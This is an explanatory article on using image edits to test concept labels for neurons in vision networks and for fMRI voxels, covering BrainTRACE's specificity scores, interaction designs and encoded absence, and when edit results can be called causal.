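Even a clean removal would test only the part of a neuron's behaviour that its label describes. LINE's final label for neuron 1255 was "weightlifting", and pictures generated from that label produced a mean activation of 1.46. Pictures of pool tables produced 0.88, dumbbells 0.72, and flat surfaces in general only 0.11. Removing the weights and the lifter from a gym photograph might reduce the activation to zero and seem to confirm the label, but it would not test the neuron's response to pool tables, which would need separate photographs and edits. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that their search tends to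 follow the highest-scoring idea and neglect a neuron's other concepts.

### Voxels in place of neurons

The largest of these studies concerns the human brain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and measures changes in blood oxygen in each one, which reflect the activity of the nerve cells there. Neuroscientists have long looked for voxels that respond more to one category, such as faces, than to others. These responses can be ambiguous in the same way as a neuron's top images, because a voxel that seems to respond to surfing may be responding to water.

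Golbari and colleagues built BrainTRACE to test such claims. It uses recordings from four people who each viewed about 10,000 photographs in a scanner. A neural network trained on these recordings predicts how each voxel would respond to the edited images, which the four people never saw. Each prediction is a single number that a vision model computes from an image, so a predicted voxel is a unit in the usual sense. Each voxel's measured responses are scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a response of 2 is two standard deviations above the voxel's average.

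GPT-5 proposed 260 concepts. For each one, BrainTRACE makes three kinds of images:

1. **Positive images.** A language model writes 300 varied prompts for the concept, and the generator FLUX.2 draws a picture for each.
2. **Semantic negatives.** The language model names ten related concepts that don't require the target. For "person surfing", they might include a man fishing, a beach and a wave. It writes ten prompts for each, and the generator draws them.
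3. **Edited images.** For 70 of the positive images, the language model writes ten instructions each that remove or replace the concept with as little change as possible. FLUX.2 carries them out.

A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, then checks the negatives and the edited images and discards those in which it detects the concept. This leaves about 400 to 500 edited images per concept. For the concept "text", the edits turn the writing on signs into shapes or paint and leave the signs and their backgrounds unchanged.

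### Scoring against the hardest alternative

BrainTRACE compares positive images with the alternatives that excite the voxel most, not with an average alternative. For a voxel v, it computes two differences:

S_neg = mean response to all positive images − mean response to the 10 semantic negatives with the highest responses

S_edit = mean over the source images of [response to the source image − highest response to any of its edits]

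The specificity score is the mean of the two. S_edit is positive when activation drops after an edit, so its sign is opposite to that of the activation change.

Suppose a voxel responds to two pictures of surfers with 2.2 and 1.8. Three edits of each picture give these invented responses:

| Source image | Source | Surfer removed | Surfboard replaced by a kayak | Surfer now standing on the beach | Drop to the highest |
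|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

S_edit is 0.5. Averaging over all the edits would have given 1.0, because removing the surfer greatly reduces the response. The highest response is more informative here because it shows that most of the activity remains when the image shows a person on a beach. If the ten hardest negatives average 1.7 and the positive images 2.0, S_neg is 0.3 and the specificity score is 0.4.

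The drawback is that one bad edit can decide the result. If the editor leaves the surfer on the wave in just one picture and the vision-language model fails to detect the mistake, that picture will probably have the highest response, and the drop will be close to zero even if the voxel is highly selective.

### The false positive rate

Golbari and colleagues compared BrainTRACE with MindSimulator, an existing method that retrieves photographs of a concept and picks the voxels with the highest predicted responses. For each concept, they took the 100 best voxels as a region. They counted a region as a discovery if its response to the concept was above zero, and as a false positive if its specificity score on new images was below zero.

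In the first participant's brain, 73.4% of concepts were false positives for MindSimulator and 26.6% were true positives. Choosing voxels by specificity, and withholding concepts with negative scores on the first set of images, gave 23% false positives and 38.7% true positives.

These percentages aren't directly comparable. MindSimulator's two figures add up to 100% because it reported a region for every concept. BrainTRACE's add up to 61.7%, so they appear to be shares of all 260 concepts, including the 38.3% for which it reported no region. If so, 37% of the regions BrainTRACE reported (23/61.7) were false positives. That is about half MindSimulator's rate, a smaller improvement than the drop from 73.4% to 23%.

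The rate for MindSimulator also depends on a very lenient criterion for a discovery. A response above zero is only above the voxel's own average, and the best 100 of roughly 40,000 voxels will meet that criterion for almost any concept. The concepts include "sky", "reflection" and "lighting contrast", for which a neuroscientist might never have claimed a specialized region. The 73.4% figure therefore does not estimate how many published claims about brain regions are wrong.

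The standard for specificity, by contrast, is high. The score uses the ten semantic negatives, out of about 80 to 100, that excite the region most. If responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the top tenth average about 1.75σ above the mean of all the negatives, so a region has to prefer the concept to the average negative by at least that much to reach zero. A region with a real preference of 1.0σ would have an S_neg of −0.75σ. A strict standard is reasonable for the claim that a region represents one concept and nothing related to it, but many regions that fail it still respond more to the concept than to most alternatives.

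Errors in the negatives make the test even harder to pass. For "sky", "reflection" and "lighting contrast", some of the semantic negatives clearly contained the concept. A region that really responds to the concept will respond to these pictures too, so they tend to be among the ten that count. If a tenth of the negatives for "sky" still showed a large sky, a perfect sky region could score close to zero. Golbari and colleagues traced a substantial fraction of BrainTRACE's remaining false positives to faulty negatives, so some of those regions may really respond to their concepts.

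### What the edits found by themselves

The published averages let us roughly separate the effect of the edits from that of the semantic negatives. The table gives these averages for each method's 50 best concepts, in regions of 100 voxels. "Max activation" picks the voxels with the highest predicted response to the generated positive images. "MindSimulator+" removes retrieved photographs that don't clearly show the concept.

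| Method | S_edit | S_neg, generated images | S_neg, measured | Response, generated images | Response, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max activation | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 2.76 | 0.70 |
| MindSimulator | 0.23 | −0.44 | 0.27 | 1.89 | 1.02 |
| MindSimulator+ | 0.38 | −0.26 | 0.41 | 2.13 | 1.12 |
| BrainTRACE | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 2.05 | 1.08 |

All four methods have a positive average S_edit, even against the edit that leaves the highest response. MindSimulator's regions fall below zero only on the generated semantic negatives, which are pictures of related concepts. The check that produced the 73.4% combined both tests, and these pictures seem to have been the harder one. The averages don't give a false positive rate for edits alone, because they cover only 50 concepts and a method can have a positive average while many of its regions fail.

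MindSimulator's region for surfing is one of the clear failures. It stayed highly active on pictures without surfing, and Golbari and colleagues suggest that it responds to water, people or body posture. The regions that BrainTRACE chose for "text" and "social scene" responded much less once the edits had removed the concept.

There were no sham edits, so it is unclear how much of S_edit comes from the editor itself. FLUX.2 used 35 denoising steps for the source images and 15 for the edits, so the edited pictures may differ slightly in quality regardless of the instruction, which could make S_edit too high. Taking the highest of up to ten responses biases S_edit downward, because random variation between edits raises the maximum. The two biases may partly cancel, but nobody has measured either.

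A significance test in the study comes close to a control. It keeps a region fixed and compares the score for its own concept with the scores for other concepts in the same region:

p = (1 + number of other concepts that score at least as high) / (1 + number of other concepts)

The same editor makes the edits that remove other concepts, so general damage affects both sides of the comparison. At p ≤ 0.05, 101 of 260 regions passed for S_edit, while about 13 would pass by chance. The comparison is still not a full control, because the region usually responds less to pictures of other concepts to begin with, which leaves less activity for the editor to destroy.

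### Predicted and measured responses

Every S_edit in the study is calculated from predicted responses. The prediction network learned from photographs, in which surfers nearly always appear with water. If a voxel responds to water, the network may have learned to predict its activity partly from surfboards, and removing the board would then lower the prediction but not the real response. The edits therefore test what the network learned about a voxel, and how well the results apply to the brain depends on the network. BrainTRACE keeps voxels whose predictions correlate with the measured responses at only 0.2, which means they explain 4% of the variation.

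Semantic negatives allow a partial check, since the recordings include real responses to photographs of related concepts. Golbari and colleagues tried several ways of ranking voxels and scored the resulting regions on separate images:

| Voxels ranked by | S_edit | S_neg, generated images | S_neg, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to generated positive images | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| S_edit only | 1.42 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
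| Generated semantic negatives only | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Combined score without measured negatives | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Combined score with measured negatives (BrainTRACE) | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Ranking voxels by edits alone more than triples S_edit. It also improves the score against generated negatives, which weren't used in that ranking, so the information from edits transfers to another kind of picture. But the score on measured responses rises only from 0.18 to 0.21. That score doesn't involve edited images, so a voxel could reasonably pass one test and fail the other. Still, there is little evidence in the table that edits by themselves find more selective voxels in the actual brain.

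Much of BrainTRACE's lead on measured data comes from using other measured data in the ranking. Without that data, the combined score is 0.45, versus 0.41 for MindSimulator+. None of the published rankings leaves out only the edits, so how much the edits contribute to the final result is unknown.

Two other results suggest that the scores capture something stable. When BrainTRACE ranked voxels for faces, bodies, places and words, between 74% and 99% of the top 100 lay in the brain areas that earlier experiments had linked to those categories. S_edit was almost the same in all four people, between 0.96 and 1.00. However, a single prediction network, trained on all participants together, produced the responses for all four.

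Measured data are scarce for many concepts, with the number of usable photographs in the recordings ranging from only a few to nearly 200 per concept. BrainTRACE therefore rejects a region with weak specificity only if the recordings cover the concept well, and otherwise calls the result inconclusive. A region with strong specificity but poor coverage becomes a candidate for a new experiment, and BrainTRACE selects positive, negative and edited images to show in the scanner. Golbari and colleagues have not yet reported such an experiment, which would be the first direct test of whether the edits lower measured responses as well as predicted ones.

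## What a drop, a rise or no change allows one to conclude

Suppose an editor removes the steam train from 40 photographs, the edited images pass the checks, and a unit's activation falls by 5.0 on average, compared with 0.5 after a sham edit. This establishes that, on these images, this edit changed this unit's activation by this much. "The unit detects steam trains" is a larger claim, and it needs three more things:

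1. The edit isolated the concept. If the smoke disappeared with the train, the drop could belong to either.
2. Researchers edited the alternatives too. A drop of 5.0 after removing the train is poor evidence for the label if removing only the rails also gives a drop of 5.0.
3. The images represent the unit's normal inputs. A unit's top images don't show whether it ignores steam trains at dusk or responds moderately to pianos. An edited image can also be so unusual that the response to it says little about ordinary photographs.

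### Explanations that remain open

Each result has several possible explanations besides the obvious one. "Artifact" here means any side effect of the editing tool, including missingness bias.

| Edit | Activation | Explanations to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Drop | The unit responds to a part or attribute of the concept, to a broader category, or to a cue that disappeared with it. An artifact lowered the activation. |
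| Removal | No change | Another cue is enough to keep the unit active. The unit was at a floor or ceiling. The edit failed. |
| Removal | Rise | The concept inhibits the unit. The fill excites it, or something that the object had hidden does. |
| Insertion | Rise | The unit responds to a part, an attribute or a broader category. The editor added a co-occurring cue. An artifact, such as a sharp outline, excites the unit. |
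| Insertion | No change | The unit also needs a second concept, which is missing. Another cue already excites it fully. The unit was at a floor or ceiling. The edit failed, or the object is too small. |
| Insertion | Drop | The concept inhibits the unit. The new object covers something that excited it. An artifact lowered the activation. |

Replacing an object with another can help show whether a unit responds to a part of the object or to a broader category. For example, a unit might output 6.0 for a steam train, 5.8 for a diesel locomotive in the same place, 5.6 for a goods wagon and 0.7 for a black shed of the same size. Removing the steam train does lower the output, but "steam train" is too narrow a label. The unit responds to railway vehicles or to something they share, such as wheels. Covering only the wheels would test whether the unit responds to them.

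A floor hides changes in units that are already off. If the value before the ReLU is −1.0 and inserting a train raises it to −0.2, the activation is 0 both times. A ReLU has no ceiling, but a sigmoid does, because the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number z into the range from 0 to 1. If removing a concept lowers z from 8 to 5, the output only falls from 0.9997 to 0.9933. In both cases, one can see the change by reading the value before the function is applied or, if that isn't possible, use source images with activations further from the limit.

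No change is therefore weaker evidence against a label than it seems. Rott Shaham and colleagues caution that when their automated system finds no evidence of something, that doesn't show it is absent. The same applies to a single edit that fails to change a unit's activation. No change becomes good evidence when the concept has verifiably been removed, the unit's activation had room to change, and no other cues remain that could keep the unit active.

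### A dog and a leash

The last of these conditions requires editing two things in combination. Among the synthetic neurons that Rott Shaham and colleagues built were conditional ones, such as a neuron that responds to a dog only if there is a leash, and either-or ones. The invented activations below compare units of these two kinds with an additive unit, which adds up separate contributions from the dog and the leash:

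| Picture | Conditional unit | Additive unit | Either-or unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dog only | 1.0 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Leash only | 0.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Both | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

All three units output 6.0 for a dog on a leash, so a photograph of one could be among each unit's top images. Removing the dog lowers the conditional unit's output by 5.5 and the additive unit's by 3.0, but doesn't change the either-or unit's.

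Removing the dog causes the largest drop in the conditional unit, so a researcher who stopped there would probably label it "dog". But a dog without a leash gives an activation of only 1.0. A dog alone fully activates the either-or unit, yet removing the dog doesn't change its activation because the leash is a redundant cue. A researcher could therefore wrongly rule out "dog". Removing only the leash invites the same two mistakes about leashes, since the conditional unit changes by −5.0 and the either-or unit by 0.

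Using all four pictures, one can check whether the leash has a different effect when a dog is present:

interaction = [a(both) − a(dog only)] − [a(leash only) − a(neither)]

This gives 5.0 − 0 = 5.0 for the conditional unit, 2.5 − 2.5 = 0 for the additive unit and 0 − 5.5 = −5.5 for the either-or unit. A positive interaction means that the two things together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative one means that they partly replace each other.

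The result depends on the picture with neither a dog nor a leash. If the additive unit's activation for that picture were 3.0 instead of 0.5, adding a leash to the empty scene would have no effect, while adding one to a picture of a dog would still raise the activation by 2.5. The unit would then be partly conditional, even though its other three activations were the same.

Researchers who study circuits inside neural networks face the same problem in activation patching, where they copy a component's activation from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) considers a component C that depends on two others, A and B. Corrupting one component in a normal run resembles removing the dog from the full picture, and restoring one component in a corrupted run resembles adding a dog to the empty picture. If C needs both A and B, corrupting either one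 has an effect, but restoring only one has none. If either A or B is enough, corrupting only one has no effect, but restoring either one does.

Editing step by step can also make the conclusion depend on the order of the edits. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a search that restores one component at a time, discards it as irrelevant if the output doesn't change, and leaves the restored value in place. When the output needs two components, this search finds only the one it tries last. The same problem arises with images if one adds a leash to an empty lawn, sees no change in the conditional unit, and then adds a dog without removing the leash. The activation rises by 5.5, and one would attribute the whole rise to the dog. Adding the dog first would lead one to attribute nearly all of the rise to the leash.

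Whether a unit counts as conditional can depend on whether one measures it before or after the ReLU. Suppose a unit's value before the ReLU starts at −5.0 and gains 5.5 from a dog and 5.5 from a leash. Its values for neither, dog only, leash only and both are −5.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 6.0, so the interaction is 0. The ReLU changes the first value to 0, which raises the interaction to 5.0. Both results are correct, because the unit adds the two contributions before the ReLU, but later layers receive a strong signal only when the dog and the leash are both present.

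Measuring the interaction takes more images than measuring a simple activation change. If the four averages have independent errors of the same size, the error of the interaction is twice that of each average. The leash-only picture is also hard to make, because an editor may remove the leash along with the dog or put another animal at the end of it. The complete design has eight pictures for three concepts and sixteen for four, so one has to choose the most likely cues.

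### Units that respond to something missing

A rise after a removal can be a genuine response to the concept. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this encoded absence. A unit encodes the absence of a concept in a given image if adding the concept lowers its activation:

a(image with the concept) < a(image without the concept)

A network can build a unit that responds to the absence of a concept by combining a negative weight on an earlier unit that detects the concept with a source of positive input. Without the positive input, the unit would never be active. This input can come from a different concept, from an average over the previous layer, or from a constant that the unit adds.

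Suppose a unit that helps to recognise Irish setters computes 2 × (red coat signal) − 3 × (spaniel snout signal). With a coat signal of 2 and no spaniel snout, it outputs 4. Adding a snout signal of 1 lowers the output to 1. "Red coat" describes only half of what the unit does, but the images that activate it most would reveal only that half, because they are unlikely to include a spaniel's snout.

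Hesse and colleagues then trained a very small network to tell whether an image of scattered coloured pixels contained a green one. After training, the output for "no green pixel" had a positive connection to a channel for red and blue pixels and a negative connection to a channel for green. This output averaged 0.22 on images without green, and inserting a green pixel into those images lowered the average to −0.11.

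In networks trained on ImageNet, they looked for the image patches that activated each channel of the last layer least. They inserted one of these patches into a random corner of each of the 100 images that activated the channel most. As controls, they inserted random patches, which cover the same area and leave similar edges, and the patches that activated the channel most. These are the average activations with patches of 48 by 48 pixels:

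| Inserted patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

A random patch lowered VGG19's average by a tenth, while a least activating patch lowered it by more than two thirds, so neither the seam nor the covered corner can explain most of the larger drop. The difference between random and least activating patches was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in a vision transformer.

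These counts show that inhibition is common, but not that nearly every unit responds to the absence of something people could name. Hesse and colleagues allow a concept to be any family of image patterns with a common effect on a unit, whether or not the patterns look related. The test also selects the patches that activate a channel least from a huge number, and nearly any channel with some negative weights will have a few that lower its average. Finding out what inhibits a particular unit requires a separate hypothesis and separate edits.

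For several ResNet-50 channels that mattered for one animal class, the least activating patches included similar animals. One channel that helped to recognise Border collies, for instance, was least active on patches showing Leonbergers, another breed of dog. However, Hesse and colleagues picked three related patches out of eight by hand for each example, and the full sets were more mixed.

Another experiment tested whether inhibition affects predictions. For each correctly classified image, it took the channel that contributed most to the prediction and pasted the eight patches that activate that channel least along the image's border. This changed the prediction in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. Some of these changes may not be due to inhibition, because a patch showing another dog is also evidence for that dog's class. When the experiment kept every activation from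 rising above its original value, the patches changed 8.2% of predictions, compared with 3.5% for random ones. Inhibition alone therefore has a measurable but much smaller effect.

A skin cancer experiment shows why a test should also add the concept to images that lack it. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs in which only harmless moles appeared with a colourful patch. Adding a patch to images of malignant moles lowered the "malignant" output from −0.06 to −0.73 on average. They then retrained the classifier with a penalty for using the patch as evidence for "harmless". It still classified only 17% of malignant moles with a patch correctly, because it still treated the patch as evidence against "malignant". Penalising both uses raised accuracy on these images to 43%. Accuracy on malignant moles without patches was 88% with either penalty, so testing only on those images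 would not have revealed the difference.

### Reading inhibition before the ReLU

The ReLU hides most inhibition, because a unit whose output is already zero cannot fall further. Starting from highly activating images, as Hesse and colleagues did, leaves room for a drop, but only down to zero. With larger patches of 64 by 64 pixels, VGG19's average fell to −0.38, a value that cannot occur after a ReLU.

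Reading a unit's value before the ReLU also makes it possible to look for inhibiting concepts. The images with the lowest values are candidates for containing them, whereas after the ReLU a large share of all images may be tied at zero. This doesn't carry over directly to every activation function. Functions such as tanh pass negative values on to the next layer, so a strongly negative output may represent the presence of a second concept rather than the absence of the first.

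Testing whether a concept suppresses a unit still requires inserting it into images, even when the unit's label contains the word "not". An older method by Mu and Andreas labels units with logical expressions such as "A and not B", based on where a unit's active regions overlap with labelled objects. When Hesse and colleagues inserted the "not" concepts from these labels into highly activating images, the average activation in VGG19 was 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches on the same channels. A unit can be inactive wherever B appears even if B does not suppress it.

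### Lifted inhibition or an exciting fill

When removing a concept raises a unit's activation, the main alternative explanation is that the unit is responding to whatever filled the gap. The ImageNet experiments by Hesse and colleagues avoided this problem because they inserted patches, which left no gap to fill.

Consider a unit whose activation rises from 1.0 to 3.0 when an inpainter replaces a spaniel with grass. Either the spaniel was inhibiting the unit or the unit responds to grass. Further edits separate these explanations:

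| Edit | If the spaniel inhibits the unit | If grass excites the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the spaniel with grass | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Replace the spaniel with bare paving | About +2.0 | About 0 |
| Replace an equal area of paving elsewhere with grass | About 0 | About +2.0 |
| Insert a spaniel on bare paving in a new image that excites the unit | Clear drop | About 0 |
| Insert a wooden crate of the same size in that place | About 0 | About 0 |

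The second row is informative only if paving itself has no effect on the unit, so using several unrelated fills is better. In the last two rows, if the crate lowers the activation as much as the spaniel does, the cause is the loss of whatever they both cover. If only the spaniel lowers it, inhibition is the more likely explanation, and replacing the spaniel with a setter or a cat would show how specific the inhibition is.

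Both explanations can be partly right. If the rise is 2.0 with grass and 1.2 with each of several other fills, removing the spaniel's inhibition probably contributes about 1.2 and the grass about 0.8. The spaniel may also have been hiding something that excites the unit, such as a ball. The ball should then be visible in the picture without the spaniel. This matters more for real pairs of photographs, because an inpainter rarely reproduces what was behind an object.

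### Whether to call the result causal

Whether to describe a successful test in causal terms is open to dispute. Rott Shaham and colleagues write on their project page that their system uses edits to "causally intervene on input space". Hesse and colleagues also define encoded absence in causal terms. Weaker wording is also defensible, because researchers edit pixels rather than the concept that the label names.

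One argument for causal language is that the experiment changes only the image. The network stays the same and a unit's activation depends only on the image, so any change in activation must be caused by a difference between the two images. Experiments on people or animals rarely allow such a simple argument.

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, show that editing an image can reveal whether a feature causes a behaviour or only predicts it. In their example, a hidden factor causes a vertical bar to appear in an image and also makes a certain behaviour more likely. A horizontal bar makes the behaviour more likely by itself. Both bars predict the behaviour equally well, but adding a vertical bar to an image does not affect the behaviour. They trained a network to make small edits that should switch the behaviour on or off. At first, almost 40% of the edits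 failed. After 20 rounds of testing the edits and retraining on the results, about 6% failed, and the network had learned not to change the vertical bars.

Part of this example doesn't apply to units, because a hidden factor can affect a unit only through the image. An edited picture and a photograph with identical pixels therefore give the same activation. Edits instead separate one concept from another, such as trains from rails.

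The objection to causal language concerns this step from pixels to concepts. Chalupka and colleagues argue that pixels constitute an image's features, as atoms constitute a table, rather than cause them. Changing a feature requires changing pixels, and the same pixels belong to several features. The researchers therefore count an edit as an intervention on one feature only if it leaves the other relevant features unchanged, which they accept is sometimes impossible. Their editing method searches for the image most similar to the original that has the desired effect, but it doesn't check that the other features stayed the same.

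A concept such as "steam train" is a human category, and countless arrangements of pixels can show a steam train or a scene without one. The measured change in a unit's response depends partly on what replaces the train, so "the effect of removing the train" has no single value until the replacement is specified.

Chalupka and colleagues define the visual cause of a behaviour by grouping together images that have the same effect on it. For a unit, each group contains all the images that produce the same activation. These groups may not match any word, and a few dozen edits can show only that one word fits better than some others.

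Even researchers who use causal language accept this limit. In the version of their brain study titled *From Activation to Causality*, Golbari and colleagues call their method BrainCause and rank voxels by a "causal score". They concede that errors in editing or checking, or too narrow a choice of edits, could leave correlated factors untested. Some of their findings may therefore be causal only relative to the alternatives they considered. Weaker wording is also justified in their study because the edits changed predicted brain responses, not measured ones.

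Comparing unedited photographs of trains and rails can show that a unit responds specifically to one of them, but an edit also holds the rest of the scene constant. Causal language is therefore accurate for the effect of the edit, while "specific relative to the alternatives tested" is safer for the concept label. For instance, a researcher could report that replacing the steam train with empty track lowered the unit's activation by 4.5 more than a sham edit did, while removing the rails or the smoke had almost no effect. The unit's response is then specific to the train relative to rails and smoke. Testing whether it is specific to steam trains relative to other locomotives would require editing in another locomotive.
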